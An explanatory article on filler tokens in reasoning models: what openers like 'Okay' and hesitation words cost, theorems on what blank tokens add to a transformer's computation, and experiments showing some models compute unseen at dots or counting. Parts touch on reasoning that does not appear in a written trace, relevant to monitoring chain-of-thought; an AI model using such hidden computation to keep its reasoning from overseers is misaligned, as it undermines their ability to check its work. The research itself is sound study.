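# Why reasoning models write filler tokens before answering

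## What do reasoning models write before they start solving, and what does it cost?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out reasoning before it answers. It reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The text before the answer is called the reasoning trace, which companies often hide from the user or show only as a summary. The text after it, meant for the user, is the visible answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach widely known in 2024, but OpenAI hid its traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 with readable traces. Newer models have since overtaken R1, but much of what researchers know about traces comes from it and from smaller models trained on its output. R1's traces tend to start with words that don't seem to help solve the problem.

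*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper on the model, prints a few of the worked examples that the company used for training. One is a competition problem about positive numbers a₁, a₂, … that add up to 17. S_n is the smallest possible value of a sum of n square roots containing those numbers, and the task is to find the one n that makes S_n a whole number. The trace begins:

> Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem where I need to find

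and then goes through the whole task again, formula and all. The next paragraph starts "Hmm, okay, let me break this down", and only after that does an idea appear, namely that sums of square roots like these often have to do with distances. (The answer, much later, is 12.)

The trace begins with "Alright", which is its opener, the first word or words. The rest of the first paragraph is a restatement, a passage near the start that repeats the question in the model's own words. "Hmm" is a hesitation word, one that marks doubt or a change of course. Another hesitation word, "Wait a second", appears four paragraphs later, when the solution is already under way. The paper's coding example opens with "Okay, I need to create a Python class" and its poem example with "Okay, I need to help the user", so these openers aren't limited to mathematics.

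The finished model writes the same way as those training examples. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) print R1's full trace for a children's word problem, which is to find how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. R1 writes "Okay, so", copies out the question word for word, adds "Hmm" and "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", and then restates the question twice more. It writes about 150 words before its first arithmetic, 2 divided by 2. Marjanović and colleagues call this opening "problem definition", the first of four stages in an R1 trace. They had another model, GPT-4o, label the stages in 400 traces from four quite different kinds of task. The problem-definition stage was about the same length in all four, while the time R1 then spent reconsidering its first solution varied.

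Other models open differently. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sampled three small models trained on R1's output and found that most of their traces on grade-school maths problems began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Alibaba model, DASD-4B-Thinking, whose traces begin with "We need". R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, starts one of its published traces with "To solve the equation" but later writes "Wait, wait. Wait." A model can therefore use hesitation words without a chatty opener, and the two may well have separate origins.

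### Two other things people call filler

Much of the research on "filler" studies text that models seldom write unprompted. Content-free filler is a run of tokens with no information about the problem, such as dots or counting, that an experimenter places between the question and the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) defines it more exactly as a sequence that is the same for every question, so it cannot carry information about any particular one. The paper tests 17 such sequences, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi and a list of animals. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) uses dots, counting and the alphabet, and also puts filler into the solved examples that come before the question, so that the filler would not be new to the model.

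By this definition "Hmm" is not content-free, because the model produced it after reading the question and could have produced something else for a different question. A restatement is even less like a row of dots, since it contains only information that was already in the question. Results on dots are therefore some evidence of what extra tokens *can* do for a model, but much weaker evidence of what "Okay" does.

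Pleasantries are a separate matter again. DeepSeek's paper includes a sample response to the question of what 1 plus 2 is. The trace gets to 3 in three plain sentences and ends. Then the visible answer begins: "Sure! Let's solve the problem step by step." Words in that position cannot help the model find the answer, because the answer is already on the page. (In a model that writes no trace, the same words would come before the solution, and this argument would fail.)

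### How a model writes one token at a time

*All About Transformer Inference*, from the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how a language model generates text. The network takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run through all the network's layers is called a forward pass. A layer is one stage of computation, which works on the output of the layer before it. Qwen3-235B, a large model used in the filler experiments, has 94 layers.

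Information moves between tokens through attention. In each layer, every token gets a *key*, which works roughly as a label for later tokens to match against, and a *value*, which is the information they take when the match is good. A token can't draw on the tokens after it, so its keys and values stay the same however the text continues. The software can therefore store and reuse them, and each new forward pass only has to process the newest token. The network can process the user's question all at once, but it has to generate its own output one token at a time, because it needs token 50 before it can start on token 51.

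When a model writes "Okay", it stores keys and values for that token in every layer, and it can use them when generating every later token. They partly encode the word itself. But because the model processes "Okay" with the question already in context, they may also contain the results of computation that the word doesn't express. The architecture allows models to use such results but doesn't guarantee that they do, so whether they do is an empirical question.

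### Where the habit could come from

A model is first trained to predict text, 14.8 trillion tokens of it for R1. All later training is called post-training, and there are a few kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate chosen example responses. Preference tuning trains it towards responses that people rate higher, usually using a reward model, which is a second model trained on comparisons between responses to predict which one people would prefer. In reinforcement learning on correct answers, the model attempts each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those whose final answer a checker marked correct.

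R1 went through all of these. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning on correct answers and no example responses. It first fine-tuned R1 itself on a few thousand conversational traces, which people had helped to rewrite, then used reinforcement learning on correct answers. Next came fine-tuning on about 800,000 further samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that combined correctness with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Any of these stages could have taught R1 to begin its trace with "Okay", or strengthened an existing tendency to do so. Marjanović and colleagues caution that R1's human-sounding patterns may owe a lot to how DeepSeek selected and edited the examples, and are not necessarily something the model found useful by itself.

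### What an opener costs

A rough figure for the computation is easy to get. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), each active parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. The word "active" matters because R1 has a design in which only part of the network runs for any given token. R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the sizes: 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. That makes

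2 × 37 billion = 74 billion operations per token.

Allow 20 tokens for the opener, which is generous, since "Okay" alone is one. The opener then takes about 1.5 trillion operations. For comparison, the mathematics samples in R1's second round of fine-tuning averaged 6,094 tokens, or about 451 trillion operations. The opener's share is

20 / 6,094 ≈ 0.3%.

DeepSeek does not specify whether the 6,094 tokens include the question and the visible answer or only the trace. This makes little difference, since the share would be 0.5% even if the average trace were only 4,000 tokens long.

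The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out attention, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. An opener has little text before it to attend to, but every later token can attend to the opener, which adds some compute. In a 6,094-token trace, pairs that include at least one of the first 20 tokens make up about two thirds of one percent of all token pairs. The opener also adds little waiting time. At 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI assumes users will tolerate, 20 tokens take a bit over half a second and the full trace takes nearly three minutes.

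A restatement is longer than an opener, and one of 100 tokens would be about 1.6% of the same trace. The share is much larger on easy problems. In the robe example, the 150 words before the first arithmetic are more than a third of a trace of roughly 420 words. Since R1's problem-definition stage hardly changes in length from task to task, it is a trivial addition on an olympiad problem but rather wasteful on simple arithmetic.

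If changing the opener moved a model's accuracy on long problems by several percentage points, a 0.3% change in the amount of computation would be a poor explanation. It would still be a possible one, because a little computation in the right place can matter a lot. In most experiments with dots, the model has to answer immediately, with no trace, so 20 extra tokens multiply the work it can do between question and answer. But a 6,000-token trace has thousands of other positions where the same work could happen, so the positions occupied by "Alright, so" are unlikely to be special.

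### Three explanations

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) examined when the benefit of written reasoning comes from breaking a problem into steps and when it comes from "simply additional forward passes". There are three possible explanations for why models write openers, hesitation words and restatements.

The computation explanation holds that filler tokens help because each one gives the model another forward pass to work on the problem before answering, so the choice of words hardly matters. The steering explanation holds that the words help by changing what the model is likely to write next. For example, "Okay" may make a long, careful trace more likely, and "Wait" makes the model more likely to take a second look. The by-product explanation holds that the tokens are left over from training and now do nothing useful.

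These predict different things when an experimenter interferes with the text.

| | Remove the tokens | Replace them with as many dots | Force them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy rises, whatever the words |
| Steering | The later text changes in length or approach | The effect of the words disappears | The later text shifts towards what usually follows those words |
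| By-product | Only the cost changes | Nothing changes | Only the cost changes |

The dots test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which replaced a model's written reasoning with strings of "...". The strings ranged in length from zero to that of the longest of 100 chains of reasoning sampled for the same question. If the model had done as well with the dots as with its written reasoning, extra computation would have been enough to explain the benefit of that reasoning.

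The dots test is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. A model that has rarely seen a row of dots after a question may do worse just because the text is unusual, which would look like evidence for steering. Better accuracy with dots does not prove that the model computed anything extra in them either. As Baherwani and colleagues point out, inserting tokens also changes the positions of everything after them and the way attention spreads over the text. Removing filler is also an imperfect test, since a model that cannot write "Okay" may well write "Alright" instead.

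Swapping one real word for another avoids some of this, because the number of tokens inserted stays the same. Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 competition maths problems with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Using a prompt format that normally produces a moderate amount of reasoning, they put either "Okay" or "We" where the reasoning starts. The model got 92.3% right with "Okay" and 82.2% with "We". Processing either token takes the same computation, so the ten-point difference cannot come from the computation at that token. But the average output was 2,753 tokens with "Okay" and 1,104 with "We", so the word seems to have affected accuracy by changing how much the model wrote afterwards. This is steering, even if it steers the model towards more computation. Someone who looked only at total length and accuracy could easily mistake it for evidence of the computation explanation.

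Liu and colleagues took this idea further by changing only the first token of existing traces, keeping up to 199 of the tokens after it unchanged, and letting the model continue. The length of the continuation still depended on the first token, so its effect on length does not come only from changing the sentences immediately after it.

Neither result rules out an origin in training habits. Yang and colleagues found that in DASD-4B-Thinking, the model that begins with "We need", later tokens attended most to "We", just as they attend most to "Okay" in Qwen3-8B. Which word has this role appears to depend on which word came first in the training examples. A word could get into the trace by accident and still steer it, because the model has also learned what normally comes next. The strict by-product explanation in the table also requires that the tokens make no difference now.

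## How could a token that says nothing help a model compute?

A row of dots adds no information to a question, but the network still runs all its layers at every dot and stores the results for later tokens to use. The dots therefore let the network do more computation before it answers, but only computation that can be done in parallel.

Filler tokens such as dots add width, which is how much a network can compute at the same time, but not serial depth, which is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. Adding dots is like adding people to a search. A hundred people can search a hundred rooms as fast as one person can search one, but they can't follow a trail of clues any faster than one person, because you have to read each clue to find the next.

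### Why dots add width but almost no depth

For example, a three-layer network might receive a question followed by dots. In layer 1, the computation at a dot can use the question's tokens. In layer 2, the computation at a later dot can use the earlier dot's layer-1 result, and in layer 3 it can use layer-2 results. A path from the question to the answer can pass through several dots, but information moves up a layer each time it moves to another token, and it never moves down. In a network of L layers, the path is therefore at most L layers long, however many dots there are.

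*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the stored results "depth-frozen". A result from layer 20 is available only from layer 21 upwards, and the network can't send it back to layer 1. This is true even if the model writes the dots itself, one at a time. If each next token is certain to be a dot, someone could fill in all the dots beforehand, run the network over them in one pass, and get the same numbers.

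A model can do more serial work when its tokens depend on earlier results. Suppose the network computes a subtotal of 7 in its last layer and writes "7". The next forward pass receives "7" as input and can process it through all L layers. If each of T tokens builds on the one before, the model can do up to T × L layers of serial work.

A layer is a rather loose unit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that have to happen in sequence. For one forward pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they get an upper bound of

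11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithm comes from attention, which has to sum over all the tokens. Adding numbers in pairs, then adding those totals in pairs, and so on, takes about log₂ T rounds. If someone puts 1,000 dots after a 1,000-token question, T doubles and the bound goes up by 20, from about 11,521 to 11,541. So dots do add some serial depth, but less than 0.2% in this case. A thousand tokens of reasoning that build on each other could take the total to about 11.5 million.

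The depth of a single forward pass has grown slowly. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar count and find no open-source reasoning model above 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the company's frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4. Developers have instead got more serial computation by having models write more. This is a good reason for long traces, but it applies only to tokens that carry information forward.

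### How much can one token carry?

A token is one choice from the vocabulary, so it holds at most log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits, as Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. For a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 17 bits. The last layer outputs thousands of numbers. If there are 4,000 of them at 16 bits each, their raw size is 64,000 bits, but the first layer of the next forward pass gets only the token.

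Seventeen bits per token can be enough to carry out a long computation. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) on a puzzle equivalent to tracking an object through a series of rotations. The object has 60 possible orientations, and the model has to name the final one. If the model can write down the orientation after each rotation, each token only has to pick one of 60 options, which takes less than 6 bits. Models trained this way solved every length up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with filler, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

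"Wait" usually carries more information than a dot but less than a written result. The model produces it after working on the problem, so it can carry information back to the first layer, but usually very little. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model has made a mistake half of the time, and that it writes "Wait" in 90% of those cases and in 10% of the others. Whether it writes "Wait" then carries about half a bit of information about whether it has made a mistake.

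A word's unpredictability doesn't measure how much information it carries about the problem, because the software draws tokens at random. If a model began half its traces with "Okay" and half with "Alright", whatever the question, the opener would carry one bit of randomness and no information about the problem. If the model always began with "Okay", the opener would add no more serial depth than a dot.

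Even half a bit of information can be useful. Whether to check the last step is a yes-or-no decision, and "Wait" makes that decision available to every layer of the forward passes that follow. The token doesn't identify the mistake, so the model has to find it in the results stored at earlier tokens or work it out again. This suggests that if "Wait" is useful, it helps mostly by affecting what the model writes next, which is the steering explanation.

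A token can also look meaningless to a reader without being empty. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave models a reserved set of new tokens, with names like C, AE and BB, and trained them to write short sequences of these instead of normal reasoning. In the first phase of training, the answer could draw on the new tokens but not on the written-out reasoning, so anything useful in the reasoning had to pass through them. The trained models did about as well as with ordinary reasoning and used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. Their traces look like filler, but the model chooses the sequence after reading the problem. (The answer can also use whatever the network stored at those tokens, so the choice of tokens may not account for all of the benefit.)

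Wang and colleagues widened the route back to the first layer by building models that feed the last layer's whole output into the next forward pass, along with the token. At a billion parameters, these models matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. They also often wrote shorter reasoning, though Wang and colleagues call their evidence on length preliminary. You would expect shorter reasoning if ordinary models write some of their tokens just to get results back to the first layer.

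### What the theorems prove

Theorists study which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve as the length of its input, n, grows. They express the results using complexity classes, which are sets of problems that need similar resources to solve.

| Class | What its problems take | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | A fixed number of rounds of "and", "or" and "not", with many operations in each round | Is there a 1 anywhere in the input? |
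| TC⁰ | The same, plus operations that count | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC¹ | A number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of n | Which way does an object face after n rotations? |
| L | Memory for only a few positions in the input | Where does a trail end, if each page names the next page to turn to? |
| P | A number of steps that grows like a power of n, such as n² or n³ | What follows from a list of if–then rules? |

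Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰. A standard conjecture is that the later classes are larger than TC⁰, and several of the results below depend on it.

Essentially all known results put transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes if the network can first write tokens of its own choosing:

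- With about log n tokens, it stays within L. They didn't find any concrete problem where so few tokens would help.
- With about n tokens, it can carry out any procedure that reads the input once and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. The rotation puzzle is of this kind.
- With a number of tokens that grows like a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P. The proof uses one token for each step of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer.

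The positive results assume two small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches. The limits hold without those assumptions. Both sets of results allow the precision of the network's numbers to grow slowly with the length of the text.

For a 1,000-token question, log₂ n is about 10, roughly the number of tokens in a long opener. The theorem gives little reason to expect much extra computing power from those ten tokens, even if each one carried its full 17 bits. But it applies to inputs that grow without limit, so it can't prove what ten tokens do at one particular length.

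The limit is much tighter for tokens fixed in advance. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a transformer with enough blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, where "enough" again means a power of n. In the proof, the network checks a statement about k positions in the input by assigning one blank to each combination of k positions, which takes nᵏ blanks, and checking all the combinations at once. For a 100-token question and k = 3, this is a million blanks. Adding more blanks never lets the network solve problems outside TC⁰. To do that, it would have to repeat some of its layers, which adds depth. The proof relies on similar idealisations, but the result seems fairly robust, since *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the type of attention and the size of the layers make little difference,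 provided each token has enough memory to tell positions apart.

This doesn't yet prove that blanks help, because a transformer might be able to do everything in TC⁰ without them. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, did prove a gain, for networks whose numbers keep the same precision however long the input is. Without blanks, such networks can compute only part of AC⁰. With enough blanks they can compute all of it. In the proof each blank stands for one gate or one wire of a circuit, and two layers of the network imitate one layer of the circuit. A network without blanks only has room for circuits up to a certain size, and some AC⁰ problems need bigger ones. (This version of the result allows a different network for each input length.)

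If the precision grows with the logarithm of n, London and Kanade also find that transformers with blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. But they could not prove that the blanks are necessary in that case, because the proof would need stronger results about the limits of TC⁰ circuits than they had.

### Dots that helped: the 3SUM experiment

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman built a task on which dots ought to help. The model gets a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in each digit position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. In one small example, the inputs are 05, 75, 22 and 13, and the last three work because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. An obvious way to solve the task is to add up every pair and check whether the number that would bring the total to zero is on the list.

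| Pair | Sum | Number needed | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05, 75 | 70 | 30 | No |
| 05, 22 | 27 | 83 | No |
| 05, 13 | 18 | 92 | No |
| 75, 22 | 97 | 13 | Yes |
| 75, 13 | 88 | 22 | Yes |
| 22, 13 | 35 | 75 | Yes |

The last three rows all find the same triple, 75, 22 and 13, so the answer is "True".

The task suits dots because no row of the table depends on the result of any other row, so the network can use a separate dot for each pair. In one layer, the computation at each dot adds the pair's two numbers. In the next layer, it searches the inputs for the missing third number. At the answer position, the network then checks whether any dot found a match. More inputs require more dots (12 inputs make 66 pairs), but the number of stages stays the same.

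The researchers trained a small Llama model (four layers, 34 million parameters) from scratch on inputs with three digits each. Half the training examples had dots before the answer, and half had the pair sums written out. They trained a comparison model to answer immediately, giving it five times as many passes over its training data. With six numbers in the list, both models could learn the task. With twelve, the model with dots got 100% right and the one without got 66%, which is close to guessing.

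To test whether the model computed anything at the dots, the researchers froze everything except the last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. The model did better with more dots and reached 98% accuracy with 60% of them. On an easier version, which a model could already solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score. These results are much better evidence of hidden computation than accuracy alone.

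A second task used the input itself as filler. The model had to count pairs of numbers that add up to zero, but the researchers shifted all the digits by one of ten fixed patterns and identified the pattern only at the end of the input. The network therefore couldn't recover the true numbers while first processing the shifted ones. When the shifted numbers were repeated after that, with dots in between, the best of five runs got 93.6% right. The best was 78.7% without any extra tokens and 95.1% with the true numbers written out. So one advantage of extra tokens is that they come after the whole question.

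The paper also proposes that dots help with problems whose quantifier depth is more than two, and that nᵏ dots are enough for depth k. Quantifiers are the phrases "there is" and "for all" in a logical statement, and the depth is how many are nested inside each other. 3SUM has depth three because it asks if there is an x, and a y, and a z, such that the three add up to zero. Attention already compares every token with every other token, so it handles two quantifiers easily, but three require checking every combination of three inputs. Fewer than nᵏ dots can be enough. About n² were plenty for 3SUM, because attention can handle the third number. The claim that a transformer can't solve such problems without dots is a conjecture, which the 66% result supports for one tiny network.

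### Why the dots were hard to learn

To learn to use dots, the models needed some training examples with the pair sums written out. When every example had dots instead, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than answering immediately. The pair sums gave the model a correct target at every step of a parallel method (researchers call this dense supervision). Training on the final answer alone was not enough for it to find the method.

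More natural written solutions didn't help either. In these, the researchers checked the first digit of each triple and went on to the second only if the first came to zero, so each step depended on earlier ones, as it does when people work through a problem. Eight of nine models trained on a mixture of these solutions and dots failed to use the dots. This matters for language models because they learn mostly from this kind of step-by-step reasoning. Very little ordinary text shows how to do many small calculations at the same time and then combine them.

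London and Kanade had the same difficulty when they trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. None of the models did better than chance when they had only the final answer to learn from. The blank tokens did help once London and Kanade added a hint at each one (whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on). The model without blanks also got hints, suited to working from left to right, but its accuracy still fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits.

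### Possible and learned are different things

A proof that some transformer can use blanks to solve a problem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. This can happen even without blanks. He and colleagues trained small transformers to solve puzzles without written steps. One puzzle is related to the rotation puzzle and also has 60 possible answers. A circuit of fixed depth can solve it at any length, but the transformers got only a quarter right at length 128 because training had not found that circuit.

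Proofs of what transformers can't do are more useful in this respect, since they also apply to trained models. He et al. prove that if you replace any transformer's trace with something that doesn't depend on the trace's contents, such as filler or a restatement, the model can do no better than the best circuit of fixed depth. If the usual conjecture is true, the model will eventually be reduced to guessing on the rotation puzzle.

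"Eventually" is an important qualification. Without writing anything down, their two-layer transformers could track about 8 rotations, the four-layer ones about 30 and the eight-layer ones about 110. Large language models have dozens of layers, so in principle they should be deep enough for quite long sequences. Yet when He and colleagues gave the puzzle in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and replaced their traces with filler, none scored above 3%, even with just four rotations. The models did equally badly on versions of the puzzle that a circuit of fixed depth can solve at any length. A lack of serial depth is therefore unlikely to explain these failures. More probably, the models never learned to do this kind of work without writing it down.

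## Do current models answer better after meaningless filler?

Many do, if they have to answer immediately. With a few dozen dots or numbers between the question and the answer, some models' accuracy rises by five to thirty percentage points, apparently without any special training. Other models gain nothing, and a model can improve on one kind of problem and get worse on another. The effect is fairly new; in 2023, language models seemed unable to use filler.

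### The early tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested filler dots on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy didn't rise on any set, however many dots there were, and it dropped slightly on two. The paper concluded that the model wasn't using the extra computation for helpful unstated reasoning.

This result is fairly convincing on algebra word problems, where written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and dots had no effect. It is weak on the other seven sets, because written reasoning itself changed accuracy by only −4.7 to +4.4 points there, which left little for dots to add. The prompt also had no solved examples with dots, and the paper suggests that the small drops may have occurred because a long row of dots was unusual input for the model.

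Later tests on models from that period support it, though. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, which includes results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With filler, GPT-3.5's score on a set of competition maths problems went from 10.9% to 10.6%, and GPT-4's went from 16.6% to 16.9%. Neither change is distinguishable from chance, even though the prompts now contained ten solved examples with filler.

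### Counting to 300

Greenblatt used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests, and a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. Greenblatt avoided better-known collections of competition problems because Claude Opus 4.5, the main model in the tests, could immediately answer 80 to 90% of their problems and did no worse on the hard ones, which suggests that it remembered them.

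Greenblatt added the word "Filler" and the numbers from 1 up to some limit after each problem, and told the model to reply with just a number and no reasoning. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also prefilled the reply, which means writing the start of it for the model. The prefilled text was "Answer:", so the model had to give its answer next.

| Opus 4.5, counting up to | 0 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
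|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 45.2% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| Arithmetic | 46.8% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 57.5% | 55.5% | not tested |

With counting to 300 as filler, the model solved about 53 more of the 907 competition problems. Comparing the two conditions problem by problem, Greenblatt found that a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in ten million. Counting to 30 produced more than half of this gain, and very long filler gave slightly worse results than moderate filler.

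It didn't matter much what the filler was. Repeated dots gave 50% on the competition problems, and 300 words of lorem ipsum, a mock Latin dummy text, gave 51%. Repeating the problem itself also adds tokens, though meaningful ones, and Opus 4.5 got 51.2% when the prompt contained the problem five times. That is nearly the same gain as from counting, so this model seems to benefit from the extra positions rather than from what is written in them.

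A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested another cause. The prompt told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", and perhaps this made the model treat the question as one where it was expected to do well. Greenblatt ran four versions to check:

| What the prompt said | Was there filler? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filler gives extra space to process the problem | Yes | 51.1% |
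| Nothing about filler | Yes | 50.4% |
| "Distractor tokens" will follow | Yes | 51.1% |
| Filler gives extra space to process the problem | No | 45.8% |

Telling the model to expect filler without providing any barely changed accuracy, while providing filler without explaining it gave nearly the full gain. Baherwani and colleagues ran a similar check with Opus 4.5 on four-digit multiplication, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. Accuracy was 71.8% without filler, 80.8% with filler alone, and 80.7% with filler and a hint about it. So the hint doesn't explain the improvement.

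### What happens at the filler positions

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model computes anything at the filler dots. Brauer and colleagues looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using problems whose intermediate results are easy to name. Each prompt included five solved examples. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
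| One fact | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letters | The last letter of the capital of an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | A chain of equations, each using the one before | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help. Opus 4.5 showed roughly the same pattern in Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test, where "pause" added 8.9 points after the question but only 1.6 before it. The computation explanation predicts this, because the model's processing at a filler token can use only the text that comes before it. Making the prompt longer or stranger doesn't seem to be enough to improve answers.

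Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the network had computed at each dot. This method takes the unfinished result at some layer, applies the step that normally produces the next token's probabilities, and shows which token the result is closest to. In the tungsten example, the two facts are 74 and 6, and their sum is 80. The first fact was usually readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got a problem wrong, both facts were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

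Even if a number can be read at a dot, the model may not use it. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They ran the model on both questions in each pair, then replaced the keys and values stored at the 100 dots of one run (the target) with those from the other (the donor), leaving the target's question unchanged.

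The transplant moved the target's answer towards the donor's, which shouldn't happen if the dots were idle. The donor's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the target's ranking of possible answers, and in 13% of pairs the model gave it outright. On the two-fact task, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler, while transplanting the other 41 had very little effect.

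In most pairs the model didn't switch to the donor's answer, so it doesn't depend on the dots alone. It can still read the question directly. With the equations, a transplant changed the answer 35% of the time but produced the donor's answer only 6% of the time, so most of the transplants that changed the answer did so by breaking the calculation. Still, the transplants are the best evidence that large language models can use content-free filler for computation, because they show that a particular number stored at particular dots affects the answer.

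The largest gains came on the equations, which is surprising because each step needs the one before it, and filler adds width but almost no serial depth. But depth probably wasn't what limited the models, since the equations take only about four steps and both models have about 60 layers. They could already solve some of these problems without filler. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with filler as without, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The extra positions may help by giving the network several chances at each step, or more room to keep its numbers apart, but the experiments don't test this.

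Unlike these two models, Kimi K2.5 had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. Brauer and colleagues switched off its reasoning by prefilling an empty trace. Filler then raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on the two-fact questions and from 31% to 46% on the equations. They also asked K2.5 to write the filler itself, giving it solved examples to copy and telling it not to reason in words. It managed this in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

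Opus 4.5 can also benefit from meaningless tokens that it writes itself, if someone asks it to write them. When it wrote the word "pause" itself, it got 82.0% on Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication problems, slightly more than when they wrote the word for it. This result doesn't show whether models write "Hmm" for the same reason.

### Why other models gain little or nothing

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on nested arithmetic like Greenblatt's and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens, and each prompt included ten solved examples. These are the results for eight of the models.

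| Model | Arithmetic without filler | Change | Multiplication without filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |
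| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |

Averages can hide the gains that some models get from filler. Ten of the 13 models allow prefilling, and their mean gain on arithmetic is 2.6 points. Three of those ten gained nine to eleven points, while the other seven changed by less than three points in either direction. Someone who pooled all ten, or tested only those seven, could easily conclude that filler does nothing.

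How well a model does without filler explains part of the difference. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, no model that started below 20% gained measurably from counting, whereas Sonnet 4 started at 28% and gained nearly seven points. A model that almost never solves a problem may have no method that extra positions could help with. GPT-5.5 already scored near the maximum without filler, so these problems are too easy to show whether the strongest models use it. The threshold can't be the same for every task, since Kimi K2 started at 18% on Brauer and colleagues' equations and doubled its score.

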